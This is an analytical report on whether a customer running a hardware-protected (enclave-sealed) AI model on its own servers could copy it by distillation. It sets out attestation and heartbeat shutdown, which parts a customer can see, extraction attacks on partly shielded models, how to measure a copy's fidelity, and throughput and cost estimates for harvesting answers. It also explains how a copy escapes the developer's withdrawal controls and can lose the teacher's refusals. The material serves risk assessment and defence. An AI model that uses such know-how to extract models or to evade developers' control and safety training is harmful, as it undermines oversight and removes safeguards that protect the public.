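# Copying a hardware-protected AI model by training on its outputs

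## What hardware protection hides and what it leaves visible

A sealed model is an AI model that runs on a customer's own machines while special hardware keeps the customer from reading it. Demand comes mostly from organisations that cannot or will not send their records to an outside service. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, point to firms that fear exposing market secrets to competitors or breaking the rules on confidential data. The developer does not want to put a product worth many millions on a disk that somebody else controls. Sealing lets the customer keep its data on its own machines, while the developer holds a cryptographic key without which the model does not run.

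Hardware protection can't hide a model's answers, because the customer has to be able to read them. A customer who asks a protected model many questions can use the questions and answers to train another model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models. A customer might use it to build an unprotected model that is nearly as capable as the protected one, and keep that capability after the developer withdraws the original. How likely this is depends on how many answers the customer can collect and how much the second model learns from them.

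### Weights, tokens and training

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it or pass it on without asking the developer. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. To write an answer, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

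Developers produce a model's weights by training it. In the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples, to teach it a task or a way of answering. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model grades the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make well-graded attempts more likely. Models that have had a lot of this training tend to write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies typically hide the full trace from users, and it is a prime target for copiers because it records how the model got to its answer.

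In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from an industry body founded by large AI developers, distinguishes authorised distillation, done inside a company or under a permissive licence, from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the developer's terms of use. A company that shrinks its own flagship into a small model for phones can train the student on the teacher's internal numbers, while an outsider has only the outputs. The outsider rarely starts from nothing, since capable models are free to download and can be fine-tuned. According to the Forum, the result then depends on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power is available for training.

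### A sealed deployment, step by step

The protection comes from a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a processor mode that keeps code and data secret even from the machine's owner. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a malicious operating system and a maintenance worker with physical access to the machine among the attackers an enclave should withstand. For AI, the enclave is usually a confidential virtual machine, a complete software computer that runs inside the physical one but keeps its contents hidden from it.

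NVIDIA, which makes most of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models, describes the procedure in two engineering posts, *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* and *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. An outline follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers them. On the customer's disks they are unreadable data.
2. The machine starts and loads the serving software into the enclave. The processors take a digital fingerprint of their own state and of that software, and sign it. The GPU signs with a private key that the manufacturer fused into the chip and that no software can read.
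3. A remote service compares the signed report with a list of known-good values. This check is called attestation. If the owner has altered the software, say so that it writes the weights to a file, the values do not match.
4. After a match, a key server sends the decryption key into the enclave, and the weights become readable there and nowhere else.
5. Prompts go in and answers come out.

Attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual answers. In NVIDIA's own benchmarks, a protected model ran at up to 98% of the speed of an unprotected one. That is a vendor's best case, but it suggests that customers lose little speed by using hardware protection.

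Google offers a hardware-protected model that runs on the customer's premises. Under the terms in Google Cloud's *how it works*, the customer buys a specific Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and gives Google its identification numbers, and a Google technician installs the software on site. The server must keep a constant internet connection to Google, which carries a regular signal called a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down until it returns.

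For the people who use it, the sealed model is an address on the local network. According to Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints*, a program on that network can send text, images, PDF documents, audio and video, and it gets a chat reply. The division between what the customer can and cannot get is then fairly clean:

| Item | Can the customer get it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Encrypted on disk, readable only inside the enclave |
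| Decryption key | No | The key server sends it only to an enclave that has passed attestation |
| Intermediate numbers inside the network | No | The computation stays in the enclave |
| Token probabilities, full reasoning trace | Only if the developer's software returns them | The developer chooses what the interface shows |
| Its own prompts | Yes | The customer wrote them |
| Final answers | Yes | They leave the enclave as readable output |
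| Speed, length of answers, hours of use | Yes | The customer runs the machine and the network |

The developer can still change the fourth row, the interface profile, which covers what a user can send and what comes back. The developer's software inside the enclave determines this profile, rather than the hardware. For example, the software can return the model's reasoning trace to the user or keep it hidden.

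### Why an enclave cannot do better than query access

Security researchers distinguish white-box access, in which an attacker can inspect the model, from black-box access, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. An enclave reduces white-box access to black-box access. It cannot also hide the outputs, because customers need to read them to use the model. Encrypting the outputs does not help, because the customer who can decrypt them is the potential attacker.

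*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) treats a model that sits wholly inside an enclave and returns only its predictions as the upper bound of protection, and explicitly does not aim to stop information from leaking through those predictions. It studies the many designs that protect less. Older enclaves ran a whole network up to 50 times more slowly than a GPU, so engineers proposed keeping a sensitive part of the network inside the enclave and computing the rest on an unprotected GPU. They hoped the exposed part would reveal no more than the predictions do.

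Zhang and colleagues sorted ten such proposals into five families and attacked one design from each. One design hid the network's last layer, another its first four layers, and another the 1% of weights with the largest values. The attacker took the exposed parts, filled in the rest from a public model, and trained this hybrid on the victim's answers. The number of answers was less than 1% of the number of examples in the victim's training data. The resulting copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made against a fully shielded model, compared with 4.24 times with no protection, so these designs lost most of the enclave's benefit. In the extended study, Li and colleagues found a range of 3.85 to 4.56 times, compared with 4.57 with no protection, so the weakest designs were almost useless.

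The designers had trained the whole network on private data before dividing it, so private information had already spread through all of it. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called TEESlice, which starts from a public model that can stay outside the enclave and trains small private additions that are kept inside. In their tests it matched full shielding with about a tenth of the computation, and Li and colleagues extended it to language models whose private part is a small set of added weights. TEESlice suits a firm that has adapted a public model, but a developer whose entire model is private has no public part to leave outside and needs full shielding, which recent data-centre GPUs offer. Their price is the obstacle. In June 2024 an H100, which has a confidential mode, cost about $30,000, while a consumer card without one cost less than $2,000.

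The factor of four is not a reliable measure of how safe query access is. The first study used convolutional networks, which mainly process images, and gave the attacker few queries, each returning a single label. A language model returns paragraphs, sometimes pages, and a customer with its own server can query it for months. The experiments show that partial shielding can be nearly as bad as none, but they provide little evidence of how well an attacker could copy a perfectly shielded model from many long answers.

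Park, Kong and colleagues show in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that attackers can infer an enclave's secrets from side effects such as timing, and Saini and colleagues show that attackers can exploit reused keys in partly shielded models. Everything that follows assumes that the hardware protection works as intended.

### Sealed models on the market

Google announced in April 2025 that its Gemini models would come to Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's software in customers' own data centres (Shirodkar, 2025). By late August the air-gapped version, which has no outside connection, was generally available, and the connected version was in preview. The first users included the Singapore government's technology agency and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. The platform offered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5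 Pro, with confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The single-server connected product entered public preview on 3 September 2025 with only Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In April 2026, NVIDIA reported a preview of Gemini on its newer Blackwell GPUs. Cirrascale, a cloud company, now sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud in connected and air-gapped form. Other suppliers sell attestation tools separately. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) describes a package in which software from the security company Fortanix attests the CPU, GPU, firmware and BIOS of a customer's cluster.

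The vendors promise to protect the model and the customer's data. Google Cloud offers to "protect model weights and prompt data in use" in its *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*. NVIDIA tells model owners that nobody can extract their intellectual property from a machine outside their control, but it lists what the design does not cover, including flaws in applications and the security of networks and storage outside the enclave. An answer that has reached the customer's network is therefore not covered. The products do what an enclave can do, but the claim that "your model cannot be extracted" applies to the weights.

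### What a copy escapes

The developer of a sealed model can stop it from running. In Google's connected product, the model stops if its heartbeat signal to Google is interrupted. An air-gapped site has no connection to Google, so a cut-off there would need another mechanism, such as a key that expires. Both methods act on the enclave, so they don't affect a student model that the customer has trained on the sealed model's answers. The student is an ordinary file of weights that runs on an ordinary machine without a key or heartbeat, and its owner can make unlimited copies. The customer can therefore keep using the student even if the developer withdraws the original because the customer has come under sanctions or someone has found a dangerous flaw in the model.

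Training on a model's outputs may not copy its safeguards either. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen prompts and answers, which a student model does not acquire by training on text. Others are behaviors the developer trained into the teacher, such as refusing to help with a weapon. A student learns these only to the extent that they appear in the answers it trains on, and a copier who collects solutions to programming problems will collect few refusals. The Frontier Model Forum goes further and writes that distilled models keep strong coding ability while having learned "little, if any," of their source's safety training. It offers no measurements, and its members own the models at risk, but the mechanism is plausible.

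### How the sealed customer differs from a user of a hosted service

Most people use commercial models through a hosted service, sending prompts over the internet to a model that runs on the developer's computers. Anyone trying to copy a model this way faces three obstacles that a customer with a sealed copy largely avoids.

Hosted services usually charge by the token, so each answer collected to train a copy costs money. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) advertises Gemini on its servers under a single licence per machine, which it calls "all you can eat per server", and promises use "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". On those terms, collecting an extra million answers takes only electricity and machine time. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, however, bases the air-gapped price on services consumed and capacity used, so a developer can still charge by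 volume inside a sealed site. Where the developer doesn't charge by volume, the speed of the hardware limits how many answers a customer can collect.

In a sealed deployment, the developer also loses the usage logs that the operator of a hosted service can search for signs of copying, such as one user requesting worked solutions to thousands of mathematics problems. Detection is hard even with those logs, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that every common copying method also has innocent uses. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says that customers keep all of their data within their local network. For many of them that is the reason to buy, so a developer who asked to read the prompts would defeat the purpose of the product. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) mention that operating metrics from the connected version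 reach the company's monitoring service. These might reveal that a server was running at full capacity day and night, but not what it was writing. Consumption at an air-gapped site does not appear in Google's console. Audit logs are available to the customer, but the customer is also the party that would be doing the copying.

The last obstacle to copying is identity. A hosted service can cap each account's use and refuse customers from certain countries, so a copier who needs volume has a reason to spread requests over many accounts under false names, as happened in the 2026 campaigns against hosted models. A customer with its own sealed server has no need to do this, because it signed a contract under its own name and bought the server for heavy use. This helps the developer, which knows who the customer is and where the machine is, and can sue. But the copier need not be the customer itself.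 Google's endpoint accepts requests from any program on the local network that presents a valid access token, and the tokens come from a key file that lasts 14 days. An employee who can reach that file, or an intruder on the network, can collect the same answers as the customer, and the developer would see no more of this than of the customer's ordinary work.

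## Deciding what counts as a near-equivalent copy

Whether a customer can copy a sealed model depends on how good the copy has to be. Recovering the weights from the model's answers is infeasible, but training a student model that nearly matches the original on school mathematics is fairly easy. An assessor should set the standard before looking at any results, because the same student can meet one standard and fail another.

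### From identical weights to equal ability

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues gave an early definition. Their attacker wants an "equivalent or near-equivalent" model, one that agrees with the target on close to 100% of the inputs the attacker cares about. They measured disagreement on inputs that resembled the target's training data and on inputs drawn at random from everything the target could accept.

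Researchers have copied small models on commercial prediction services. With 650 queries to Amazon's service, they made a copy of a digit classifier that matched the original on every input they tested. The classifier was a logistic regression, a model so simple that each probability it returns gives the attacker an equation in its weights, and with enough equations the attacker can solve for them. Nobody knows how to solve for all the weights of a large language model this way. Random inputs are also a poor test of a language model, since no customer would send a random string of tokens.

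*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out four goals for a copy $\hat{O}$ of an original model $O$, from strictest to loosest.

- **Exact extraction:** the copy has the same architecture and the same weights.
- **Functionally equivalent extraction:** $\hat{O}(x) = O(x)$ for every possible input $x$.
- **Fidelity extraction:** the copy maximises $\Pr_{x \sim D_F}[S(\hat{O}(x), O(x))]$, the probability that its output is similar to the original's on inputs from a chosen distribution $D_F$. The copier also chooses the measure of similarity, $S$.
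- **Task accuracy extraction:** the copy maximises $\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D_A}[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = y]$, the probability that it gives the correct answer $y$. It does not matter what the original would have answered.

A copier cannot recover a model's exact weights from its outputs alone. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the model's answers, so the copier cannot tell the two versions apart however many questions they ask. Either version works equally well.

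Jagielski and colleagues achieved functional equivalence for two-layer networks that returned very precise numbers. They also proved that some networks are hard to copy this exactly, by constructing ones that give a non-zero output on only a tiny fraction of inputs, which an attacker has to find by searching. If each input value can take 256 levels, as in an ordinary digital image, copying such a network only 30 neurons wide would take on the order of 10²⁴ queries. These are worst cases that nobody would deploy. For commercial language models, researchers have used token probabilities to recover a single layer, but not the whole model.

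A student trained on the original's answers has high but imperfect fidelity to it. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* that a leading copying method reached 94.25% agreement with an image classifier on test images, even when the copier had the classifier's architecture, initial weights, training data and training settings.

For a language model, fidelity is harder to define, because two good answers to the same question rarely use the same words. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) measures a judge's advantage over guessing when it tries to tell the teacher from the student. Distillation cut that advantage from 0.158 to 0.081 for a student from the Qwen family of open models. The student's answers moved closer in meaning to the teacher's, but the judge could still tell them apart more often than chance. *Do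 Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) found that ability and fidelity can move in opposite directions as a copier collects more answers.

The right standard depends on what the copier wants. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the copier wants the model's economic value, from reconnaissance, where the copier uses the copy to prepare attacks on the original. Reconnaissance needs fidelity, because an attack developed on the copy is more likely to work on the original if the two share weaknesses. A customer who wants to keep working after the developer withdraws the model needs only ability, and correcting some of the original's mistakes would make the copy better while lowering its fidelity. For a decision about releasing a sealed model, near-equivalence should therefore mean nearly equal ability on tasks. This is also the easiest of the four goals to reach,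 so a developer who sets a stricter standard will underestimate the risk.

### The share of the gap closed

A student's final score includes whatever it could do before it saw any of the teacher's answers. The share of the gap closed removes that part:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{copy} - \text{start}}{\text{teacher} - \text{start}}$$

The closeness of a copy can be measured as the share of the score gap between the student and the sealed teacher model that distillation closes, with both models taking the same test. If the student scores 40 before distillation and 70 afterwards, and the teacher scores 80, the student has gained 30 of a possible 40 points, a share of 0.75. A share of 0 means that the student gained nothing the test can measure, and 1 means that it matched the teacher's score.

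The result depends heavily on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), scored several models on the same tests when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that GPT-5.4 mini is a student before distillation, GPT-5.5 is its teacher and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the finished copy. (In reality DeepSeek could not have started from GPT-5.4 mini, whose weights OpenAI keeps private.)

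| Test | Start | Teacher | Copy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, competition mathematics | 93% | 96% | 96% | 1.00 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025, competition mathematics | 90% | 100% | 97% | 0.70 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 87% | 96% | 90% | 0.33 |
| PortBench, rewriting software in another language | 41% | 78% | 44% | 0.08 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32% | 71% | 32% | 0.00 |
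| CAISI's combined rating | 749 | 1260 | 800 | 0.10 |

The mathematics tests are too easy to distinguish these models. All three score at least 90%, and on PUMaC only three points separate the weakest from the strongest. A student could match its teacher on these tests and still lack most of what makes the teacher better. On the combined rating, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

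The share is also misleading when the student has already seen some of the test questions. Suppose that 30 of a test's 100 questions were in the student's training data, with their answers. The student gets those 30 right from memory and 40% of the other 70 right, the same rate as before. It scores 58, a share of 0.45, even though its ability hasn't improved. A copier who collects prompts from public sources can cause this by accident.

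Published scores show signs of the same problem. On DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI, whose tests included unpublished ones, found it about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, puts open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. It suggests that developers left test questions in their training data or tuned their models to the tests. That's plausible, but some of the difference may arise because all the reasoning benchmarks, where the gap was widest, were private, and because outside companies that host open models for private testing sometimes run them imperfectly.

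The share of the gap that the student closes becomes unstable when the student starts close to the teacher. If the student improves from 76% to 79% and the teacher scores 80%, the share is 0.75, but the student has gained only three points. On a 200-question test, a model that can answer 80% of the questions will often score two or three points too high or too low by luck, so a repeat of the test might put the share at 0.25 or above 1. An assessor should ask for the three scores and their margins of error along with the share.

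### One skill, general ability and long tasks

A customer that processes insurance claims may need only one or two of the teacher's skills, and narrow skills are much cheaper to copy than general ability. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares student models made by training Qwen models on the answers of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. R1 scores 97.3% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. A student with 7 billion weights scored 92.8% on MATH but only 49.1% on GPQA. A student with 1.5 billion weights still scored 83.9% on MATH, but its 33.8% on GPQA was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

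Ho estimates that distillation could bring a developer very close to broad frontier ability with several times less computing power, and save much more on specific narrow skills, but calls the evidence patchy. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, explains why general ability takes more work. Answers from a stronger model help a student model get started in a new field, but developers then have to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning before the student comes near the best open models.

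Scores on short questions are also a poor guide to long agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools such as a command line. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it will finish 90% of the time, although a short-answer test would barely separate the two. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the gap, but there is evidence that models with similar scores on short tasks can differ on long ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. On narrow tasks it performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On long attacks against simulated networks it performed like Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

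A developer cannot test a copy that a customer has not made yet, but it can train a trial copy and test that. The tests should fit the question:

| Question | Tests to demand |
|---|---|
| Does the copy match the teacher at one skill? | New, unpublished problems in that skill, hard enough that the teacher fails a good number of them |
| Does it match the teacher's general ability? | Tests across many subjects, chosen before anyone sees results, including subjects missing from the copier's prompts |
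| Does it match the teacher on long agentic tasks? | Tasks that would take a skilled person hours, with the same tools and token limit for each model and several attempts at each task |
| Does it behave like the teacher, mistakes included? | The rate of agreement on prompts like the customer's, and a judge's success at telling the two apart |

CAISI's evaluation is a good template for the test of general ability. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, included two that it considered uncontaminated, and controlled the tools and token budgets so that the results were comparable.

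### What the customer could download anyway

A copy of a hardware-protected model adds little if whoever holds the copy could have downloaded an equally good model. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

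Four months is a fairly generous estimate of how far open models lag. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of simulated re-scorings. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies do not always release their best models. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the frontier; CAISI put it eight months behind. For hacking skills, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of six to seven months, from October 2026.

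A small lag between open-weight models and the sealed model makes copying easier, because the student can start from the best open-weight model and has less to learn. It also reduces the harm a copy adds. If open models are four months behind the sealed model and keep pace, a perfect copy gives the customer about four months' advantage over someone who waits for an equivalent open model. The developer's power to withdraw the model also matters less, because the customer can switch to an open model that is only slightly weaker.

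An older sealed model may be no better than an open-weight one. On Epoch's index, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in Google's single-server preview that September, scores 140.4. Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba released with open weights in July 2025, scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap, and a combined index can miss a skill that a particular customer needs. Even so, most customers would have had little reason to copy the sealed model.

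The position is different when closed models have just made a large jump. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability, from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. A good copy of one of those closed models would give its owner an ability that no downloadable model has. If the owner published the copy, everyone else could use it too. The developer should therefore compare the sealed model with open ones on the particular skills that worry it, and repeat the comparison as new models appear.

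The open-weight baseline also affects which score should count as the student's starting point, because a copier could train the student on an open model's answers instead of the sealed model's. Lambert notes that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one. Suppose a student scores 40 before training, 60 after training with an open teacher, and 70 after training with the sealed model. The sealed model scores 80. The student has closed 0.75 of the gap measured from 40, but 0.5 measured from 60, which counts only the ten points that the sealed model added beyond the open teacher.

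### A copy without the teacher's refusals

A copy that has the original model's abilities but not its refusals is still equivalent for a company that uses it to summarise contracts. It is more useful than the original to someone who wants help with a weapon, so the developer has reason to regard it as more dangerous.

A copy can lack the teacher's refusals and still have a high overall agreement rate. If the teacher refuses one prompt in a thousand, a copy that never refuses can still agree with it 99.9% of the time. Ordinary ability tests also miss the difference, because they contain few dangerous requests. The assessor needs a separate test that gives the same harmful requests to the teacher, the student before distillation and the copy. The student's original behaviour matters because many open-weight models already refuse some requests, and further training may weaken those refusals.

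Missing refusals matter less when the copy's owner is determined to misuse it, because anyone who holds the weights can train away any refusals the copy inherited. AISI found that the safeguards on open models are easy to bypass because no one controls access, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Missing refusals matter more when the owner means no harm, for example when a company gives the copy to thousands of employees and assumes that it will behave like the original. With a misuser, the main concern is whether the copy can help with something dangerous that no downloadable model can. The teacher's refusals offer some protection, because a copier who gets a refusal has no answer to train on, but the student may still learn much of the underlying skill from answers to harmless questions in the same field.

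## Counting the answers a customer can collect

A student model learns only from the answers the customer collects. Estimating how many answers a customer could collect from a sealed server is mostly arithmetic, because the server produces tokens at a measurable speed and the customer can save everything that leaves the enclave. Estimating how many useful questions the customer has is harder.

### Queries, prompts and the interface

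*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a copier with three quantities, written $(Q, D, P)$.

- **Query budget, $Q$:** the total number of requests the copier can send to the teacher.
- **Data budget, $D$:** the number of distinct prompts the copier has.
- **Interface profile, $P$:** what the copier can send to the model and what comes back.

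The interface profile has three stages. First, a service may accept only a prompt, or it may also let the user adjust settings such as randomness or write the first words of the model's answer. The provider may then process the output, for example by filtering it, cutting it short or replacing the reasoning trace with a summary. Finally, the service may return text alone or add token probabilities and the model's calls to tools.

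The profile affects how much the copier gets from each answer more than it affects how many answers the server can produce. Suppose the model writes a 3,500-token reasoning trace and a 500-token answer, and the software hides the trace. The server still has to generate all 4,000 tokens, but the copier receives only 500.

Queries and prompts need separate counts because they take different amounts of money and work to obtain. Another request to the teacher costs money on a hosted service and almost nothing on a sealed one, while somebody has to find or write each additional good prompt. If the number of queries $Q$ is larger than the number of prompts $D$, the copier can send the same prompt several times and keep the best answers. If $Q$ is smaller, the copier has to choose which prompts to send. According to Libon and colleagues, earlier work on copying language models used a single budget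 and assumed one query per prompt.

In a case study on school mathematics, collecting more answers to the same prompts helped the student model a great deal when the teacher's answers had been altered to hinder copying, but hardly at all when they had not. A copier with an unaltered teacher and a fixed set of prompts may therefore gain little from a larger query budget, at least on problems the teacher usually gets right.

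*BRIDGE* (2025), a method for training very small students, uses a single budget that suits a hosted service. It allows far fewer paid calls than there are available prompts, so the copier has to pick the best prompts. It counts calls rather than tokens, partly because hosted services limit requests and partly because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. A customer with a hardware-protected model has the opposite problem, with plenty of calls but a limited stock of prompts. Tokens are also the better unit for this customer, because the server takes about 200 times as long to write a 100,000-token answer as a 500-token one.

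### One server, one day

The number of answers a server can produce is

$$N = \frac{\text{output tokens per second} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{share of capacity used}}{\text{tokens per answer}}$$

If a server writes 10,000 tokens a second and the copier has the whole machine, it produces 864 million tokens a day. At 4,000 tokens per answer, including reasoning, that is 216,000 answers a day, or about 6.5 million in 30 days. Known copying campaigns against hosted models involved millions of exchanges, so one server could reach that scale in weeks or months.

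Few customers would buy a server only to copy the model on it. If employees keep the server fully busy for ten hours on each of five weekdays, it is idle for 118 of the week's 168 hours, or 70% of the time. A copier using only those idle hours could collect about 152,000 answers a day on average without slowing anyone's work. Answers that employees request during the day also count if the customer saves them. If the developer caps output, the cap would replace the hardware's speed in the formula.

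### Replacing the assumed speed with measurements

The best public measurements come from MLPerf Inference, a set of speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Its offline test gives the machine all the prompts at once and measures total output, while its server test requires each answer to start and proceed quickly. The offline result is the relevant one because someone copying a model can wait for the answers.

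The tests include DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. MLCommons reports that the prompts for this model average 800 tokens and the answers 3,880, close to the 4,000 assumed above. On a server with eight H200 GPUs, the kind that Google's connected product uses, NVIDIA measured 1,253 tokens a second per GPU in the offline test, or 10,024 for the whole server, almost exactly the assumed speed. MLCommons had not verified NVIDIA's result.

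Newer machines are much faster. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists 58,913 tokens a second for the same model on eight B200 GPUs, almost six times the H200 figure. Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0*, a cloud company's account of its own results, gives 673,936 tokens a second for a rack of 72 GB300 GPUs. The table applies the formula to these speeds, assuming each machine runs all day at full load.

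| Machine and model | Output tokens per second | 500-token answers a day | 4,000-token answers a day | 100,000-token answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200, DeepSeek-R1 | 10,024 | 1.7 million | 217,000 | 8,700 |
| 8 B200, DeepSeek-R1 | 58,913 | 10.2 million | 1.27 million | 51,000 |
| 8 B200, gpt-oss 120B | 91,487 | 15.8 million | 1.98 million | 79,000 |
| 8 GB300, Llama 3.1 405B | 2,168 | 375,000 | 47,000 | 1,900 |
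| 72 GB300, DeepSeek-R1 | 673,936 | 116 million | 14.6 million | 582,000 |

The columns for short and very long answers are rough because they use the same machine speed for every answer length.

The number of answers a copier can collect depends heavily on their length. A server that could write more than a million short replies a day would produce only thousands of records of long agentic tasks. *NVIDIA*, a Pulse 2.0 news report, cites data from OpenRouter, a model marketplace, suggesting that agentic work uses about 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

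A model's size is a poor guide to its speed. NVIDIA reports 271 tokens a second per GB300 GPU for Llama 3.1 405B and 9,821 for DeepSeek-R1, even though Llama has fewer weights. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, while Llama uses all of them. The two tests also use different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. The developer of a sealed model can measure its speed, but outsiders can only guess it because developers rarely publish the size or design of their closed models.

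The real count could be lower than these figures because companies tune their systems for MLPerf and the tests use fairly short prompts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tested the open model Kimi K2.6 on prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* reports 3,449 tokens a second per GPU when each user receives 50 a second. The firm's cost figures count input and output tokens together, according to its *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*. If its speed figures do too, only a ninth of those tokens are answers, or about 3,100 a second across eight GPUs.

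The number of answers also depends on how the software divides the machine between users. GPUs write the most tokens per second when they work on many requests at once, although each request then runs more slowly. In a July 2026 test reported by CoreWeave (2026), a cloud company, a system wrote 441,740 tokens a second while handling 16,384 requests, or about 27 a second for each. At that pace a 4,000-token answer takes two and a half minutes, which would annoy a person waiting for it but is fast enough for a program collecting answers overnight. In a comparison based on fast replies for agentic work, NVIDIA credits an H200 with 90 tokens a second. Eight H200s at that speed would write about 15,600 answers a day, compared with 217,000 in the offline test.

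Software updates increase the number of answers a customer can collect. NVIDIA reports that offline throughput for DeepSeek-R1 on GB300 GPUs rose by a factor of 1.68 in six months on the same hardware. The enclave slows the model only slightly. An assessor should therefore measure the sealed model's speed on the customer's hardware at full load, and repeat the measurement after each major update.

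### What a million answers cost

A customer who has already paid for a sealed server and an unlimited licence pays only for electricity. If the example server draws 10 kilowatts and electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, running it costs $36 a day. Generating a million answers takes 4.6 days and costs about $167, or 4 cents per million tokens. Cooling would add to this. Newer machines use less energy per token. NVIDIA claims that its GB300 system produces 2.8 million tokens a second per megawatt, which would cost 1.5 cents per million tokens at the same electricity price.

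The hardware may not be free, since a copier who keeps it busy could force the customer to buy more. NVIDIA puts the cost of an H200 at $1.41 an hour. Including all eight GPUs at that rate raises the cost of a million answers to about $1,250.

Customers of a hosted model pay by the token. Each dollar charged per million output tokens adds $4,000 to the cost of a million answers of 4,000 tokens. With prompts of 800 tokens, each dollar per million input tokens adds another $800. Prices differ between models and change often, so the hosted prices in this table are illustrations. They leave out the cost of input.

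| Way of collecting a million answers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Sealed server, electricity only | $167 |
| Sealed server, with GPUs at $1.41 an hour | $1,250 |
| Hosted service at $10 per million output tokens | $40,000 |
| Hosted service at $25 per million output tokens | $100,000 |

The hosted route costs tens or hundreds of times more, but a serious company could afford $40,000. Price alone gives a customer with a sealed server a decisive advantage only at much larger volumes. A hundred million answers would cost $4 million through the hosted route, at $10 per million tokens, and about $17,000 in electricity on the sealed server. Collecting them on the sealed server would take 463 days with eight H200s, or 79 days with eight B200s.

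Using an open model as the teacher instead would also be cheap. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* estimates that Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, costs $0.26 per million tokens, input and output combined, to run on AMD GPUs at large cloud companies' prices.

### Useful prompts run out first

Libon and colleagues tested copying with 5,231 school mathematics problems. The example server could answer all of them in 35 minutes, even at 4,000 tokens per answer. At that length, a customer would need 6.5 million prompts to keep the server busy for a month, or would have to reuse the same ones.

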